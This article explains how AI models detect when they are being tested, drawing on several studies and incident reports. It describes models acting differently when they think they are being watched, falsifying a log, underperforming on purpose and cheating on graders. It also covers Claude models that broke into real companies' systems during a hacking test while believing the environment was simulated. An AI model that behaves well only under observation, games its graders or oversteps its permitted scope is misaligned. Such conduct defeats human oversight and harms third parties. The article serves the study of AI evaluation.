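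A test also has to react to what the model does. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* describes tests that start from real conversations, with identifying details removed. But when the model being tested uses a tool, another language model invents the tool's reply from a copy of the project's files and a record of earlier replies. Inconsistent replies can show that the environment is artificial. OpenAI adds that a setting one generation of models found realistic may look obviously fake to the next.

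Noosphere89's proposal depends on developers controlling everything the AI learns, but today's models learn from human writing, including writing about tests. In a 2025 study by Joe Needham and colleagues, the best models could name the benchmark that a conversation came from. They also recognized formatting and synthetic web pages as signs of a test, according to The Decoder's *AI models can spot when they're being tested and act differently*.

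Needham and colleagues showed nine models 1,000 transcripts, half from tests and half from real use, and asked which were which. They scored the answers by AUROC, the chance that a model rates a random test as more test-like than a random real conversation. Gemini 2.5 Pro did best, with 0.83 overall and 0.95 on transcripts in which an AI agent used tools. People scored 0.996 on those agent transcripts, so the tests differed from real use in ways people could detect. On ordinary chats, the best models scored between 0.71 and 0.77, and people scored 0.81.

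Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026), in *EvalDetectBench*, repeated the exercise with newer tests and models. Their collection has 413 transcripts from tests and 333 from real use. They also chose the wording of the questions separately for each model, because questions that work well on one model can do little better than chance on another. The 12 models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, and the newest model from each of the three big American developers was the best of its family:

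| Developer | Score of the oldest model tested | Score of the newest model tested |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 0.76 | 0.89 |
| Google | 0.76 | 0.87 |
| OpenAI | 0.78 | 0.83 |

Some of the rise in Anthropic's scores may come from model size rather than release date, since the lowest score belongs to Haiku, the company's line of small models. Scores from the two studies also aren't comparable. Gemini 2.5 Pro, for example, got 0.83 on one set of transcripts and 0.76 on the other.

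Writing style also affects the results. When six models judged each other's real conversations, all six rated Claude Opus 4.5's as the least test-like. Li and colleagues attribute about 11% of the variation in these judgements to which model wrote the transcript. They partly correct for this when they have real conversations from the judge's own model family.

These studies measure whether a model can recognise a test when asked. Li and colleagues treat the result as an upper limit on what the model would detect unprompted. But this assumes that the model answers honestly, which nobody has checked. A model could hide the ability by answering wrongly.

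Researchers can partly get around this by looking inside a model. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) found that a probe of internal activity could separate test prompts from real ones in all six models examined, with an AUROC above 0.7. But a model may hold this information without using it.

*Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests* (Chow, 2026) reports that Chinese models went from almost no awareness of being tested to nearly the level of American models within a few months.

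### From 2% to 20.6%

Models also suggest that they might be in a test without being asked. In September 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deception, reported that this became more common during o3's training. Over a stretch of reinforcement learning meant to improve the model's abilities, the share of alignment tests in which it wrote that it might be being tested rose from 2% to 20.6%.

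This happened before any safety training, and the training tasks included no alignment tests. In a follow-up post from March 2026, OpenAI adds that the rate on tests of ability stayed at zero, so the model hadn't simply learned to mention alignment tests everywhere.

The post treats this as part of a broader habit that OpenAI calls *metagaming*, which means reasoning about how somebody might grade or monitor a task when the task doesn't mention it. OpenAI suspects that training favours metagaming because working out what a grader rewards is useful for almost any graded task. In one test, o3 learned that a high score would block its release, and it reasoned more and more about being tested as training went on. When the researchers reversed the rule, so that a *low* score would block its release, there was no such increase.

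OpenAI also compared o3 near the end of this training with the version it released, which had been through alignment training as well.

| Test | Metagaming, before and after | Misconduct, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Falsifying a log to avoid a penalty | 54.9% → 2.7% | 95.2% → 0.7% |
| Doing badly on purpose so as not to lose abilities | 23.5% → 54.5% | 1.7% → 10.8% |
| Claiming to have finished an impossible coding task | 62.1% → 58.3% | Not given |

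The log test looks like a success, but OpenAI can't yet tell whether o3 learned to behave well for good reasons or learned not to write its calculations down. The company warns that training directly against this kind of reasoning could teach a model to hide it. Developers also turn misconduct they catch in real use into new tests, then try to improve the model's results on them. If a model misbehaves only where it correctly expects no monitoring, this process may never correct the misbehavior.

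In its 2026 Risk Report, Anthropic accepts that models may recognise tests more consistently than researchers can detect, and may also understand more about how people monitor them, according to Kumari's *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable*.

### What models do when they suspect a test

Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, compared how often six OpenAI models respected warnings in a safety test and in similar situations from real programming work. All six respected them less often in the test, by between 10.2 and 37.4 percentage points, according to Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026). One might instead expect a model that recognises a test to behave better in it.

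The models wrote that they might be in a test in 57.0% to 83.7% of the test cases and 4.6% to 23.5% of the real ones. Their beliefs about the test's purpose seem to have mattered more. When a model correctly guessed that the aim was to respect warnings, it respected them 61.3% of the time. When it thought the aim was to resist malicious instructions planted in its materials, it respected warnings 22.8% of the time, presumably because it took the warning for one of those instructions.

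Hsu and Arnesen checked this by changing what they told the models. Telling them only that it was a test made no significant difference, but naming the right aim improved the results substantially, and naming the wrong one made them substantially worse. The test cases match the real cases only approximately, and the sample was small, with six models from one company. Still, models that did better in the test also tended to do better in real use, so the test was useful for comparing models even though it gave the wrong rates.

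A model can also behave worse because it expects to be graded. After the attack on Hugging Face, Richard Qi and colleagues at Anthropic trained a version of Claude on the worst training tasks they could find, many of them faulty or impossible. Astral Codex Ten's *Mysteries Of AI Generalization* describes the result. The model cheated freely on graded tasks but, like ordinary Claude, it refused to help with a terrorist plot or to escape onto the internet. The researchers could get it to do such things by telling it that it would be graded and putting a visible grader in its environment.

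Other models do seem to cheat less when told they are being tested. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) added a line to a honeypot saying that it was part of a benchmark of agents' behaviour. The line cut Claude Fable 5.2's cheating from 34% of runs to 7%, but the older Fable 5.1's only from 57% to 53%. Fable 5.2 still cheated on a programming task with flaws that nobody had planted as bait. peralice suspects that it exploits weak graders about as much as Claude Opus 5.5, although it cheated only about a third as often across a set of honeypots. The study took a few days, and it tested the added line in only one environment. If the line has the same effect in other environments, developers who rely on honeypots will overrate the model's honesty.

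Developers can try to make the model less suspicious instead of making the test scenario more convincing. Anthropic did this with Claude Sonnet 4.5 by suppressing internal features, which are patterns of activity that correspond to particular concepts. A speaker in *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem* explains that suppressing the features for fake or suspicious content made the model mention tests much less and misbehave more. Some of its good behaviour had apparently depended on its suspicion. The method lets testers see what a less suspicious model would do, but the altered model may differ in other ways. For example, a model worse at noticing suspicious content might also be worse at noticing a real fraud.

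### Real companies mistaken for part of the exercise

A model can also mistake the real world for a test. On 30 July 2026, Anthropic published *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations*. After OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face attack, Anthropic had reviewed 141,006 test runs and found six in which a Claude model had broken into the systems of real organisations. The six runs involved three organisations, and the two that Anthropic had managed to reach hadn't noticed the break-ins.

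In each run, the model had to find a piece of secret information by breaking into an invented company's computers. According to the instructions, the environment was a simulation with no internet access, but the machines were connected to the internet because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the outside firm that ran the test environments. The instructions also set no limits on where the model could look, and neither company was watching closely enough to notice.

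Anthropic's account of what the models believed comes from the reasoning they wrote down.

| Model | Outcome | What its reasoning shows | Did it stop? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 (four runs) | Access to a company's credentials and several hundred rows of live data | It recognised in all four runs that the system was real, and in two it decided that the real company must be part of the exercise | No |
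| Claude Mythos 5 (one run) | Harmful software that ran on 15 real systems, and access to a security company's systems | It considered that it might be on the real internet, then decided that it was in a simulation | No |
| An internal research model (one run) | Access to one company's application | It treated its targets as simulated for most of the run, then concluded that this one was real | Yes |

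So not all the models thought they were in a simulation. Mythos 5 apparently did, after some doubt. Early in the run, it wrote that its plan would be "NOT okay" on the real internet. It then dismissed this worry, partly because it didn't recognise the authorities that vouched for its secure connections, although they were genuine. It also took the date, 2026, as proof that someone had staged the environment.

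Opus 4.7's behaviour is harder to excuse. Anthropic writes that when a model recognised a system as real and carried on, it did so because it assumed this was part of the challenge. But Anthropic reports that reasoning in only two of the four runs, and doesn't say what the model was thinking when it continued in the other two.

Anthropic regards the incidents as closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, and it saw no sign of a model pursuing its own goal. This is a reasonable reading of the evidence for Mythos 5 and the research model, though Anthropic says that even they went further than it would want. Anthropic is encouraged that the newest model was the one that stopped, but it warns against concluding much from three separate incidents that weren't a controlled comparison. A model's written reasoning is also an imperfect record of what it believes. When Anthropic published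 its account, it was still discussing an independent review with METR.

### When better tests make reality look fake

The date that misled Mythos 5 shows how a real environment can look artificial. A model's training data ends before people start using the model, so it is always used at a later date than its data covers. Real computers also have odd names, missing files and error messages. A flaw is good evidence of a test only if real environments rarely have flaws like it, and models seem to treat such flaws as stronger evidence than they are. The Decoder reports that all nine models in Needham and colleagues' study guessed "test" too often.

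Making tests more realistic doesn't fix this mistake and can make it worse. Anthropic points out that hacking tests commonly include realistic details, so a realistic target doesn't show a model that it has left the test. If tests were perfectly realistic, nothing in the scene would help the model tell them from real tasks, and it would have to go by how common tests are. If it knew that 99 of every 100 hacking tasks were tests, it would be 99% sure that it wasn't harming anyone, even during the real one.

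Believing it is in a test deters an AI that wants to seize power and fears being caught, but it removes the reason for restraint in an AI that holds back only to avoid harming real people. Ivanov accepts a model that suspects tests during real use as a by-product, but this is acceptable only if the model behaves just as carefully when it thinks nothing is real. Noosphere89's proposal carries a similar risk because it would deliberately give an AI false beliefs about the world. Anthropic's models had one false belief, that they had no internet access, and companies outside the test were harmed as a result.

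A model could stop if it sees even a small chance that its target is real, especially before an action that nobody can undo. Similarly, Anthropic considers Mythos 5's conduct less than ideal, whatever the model believed. But a model that refused to attack anything that might be real would also refuse many legitimate tests, and its developers wouldn't learn how dangerous it could be.

As a simpler precaution, Anthropic suggests giving the model an exact list of the systems it may attack. The model can then check the list instead of working out whether a system is real. The developers still have to make sure the list is right and the network is closed. In the three incidents Anthropic reported, neither it nor Irregular knew the network was open.
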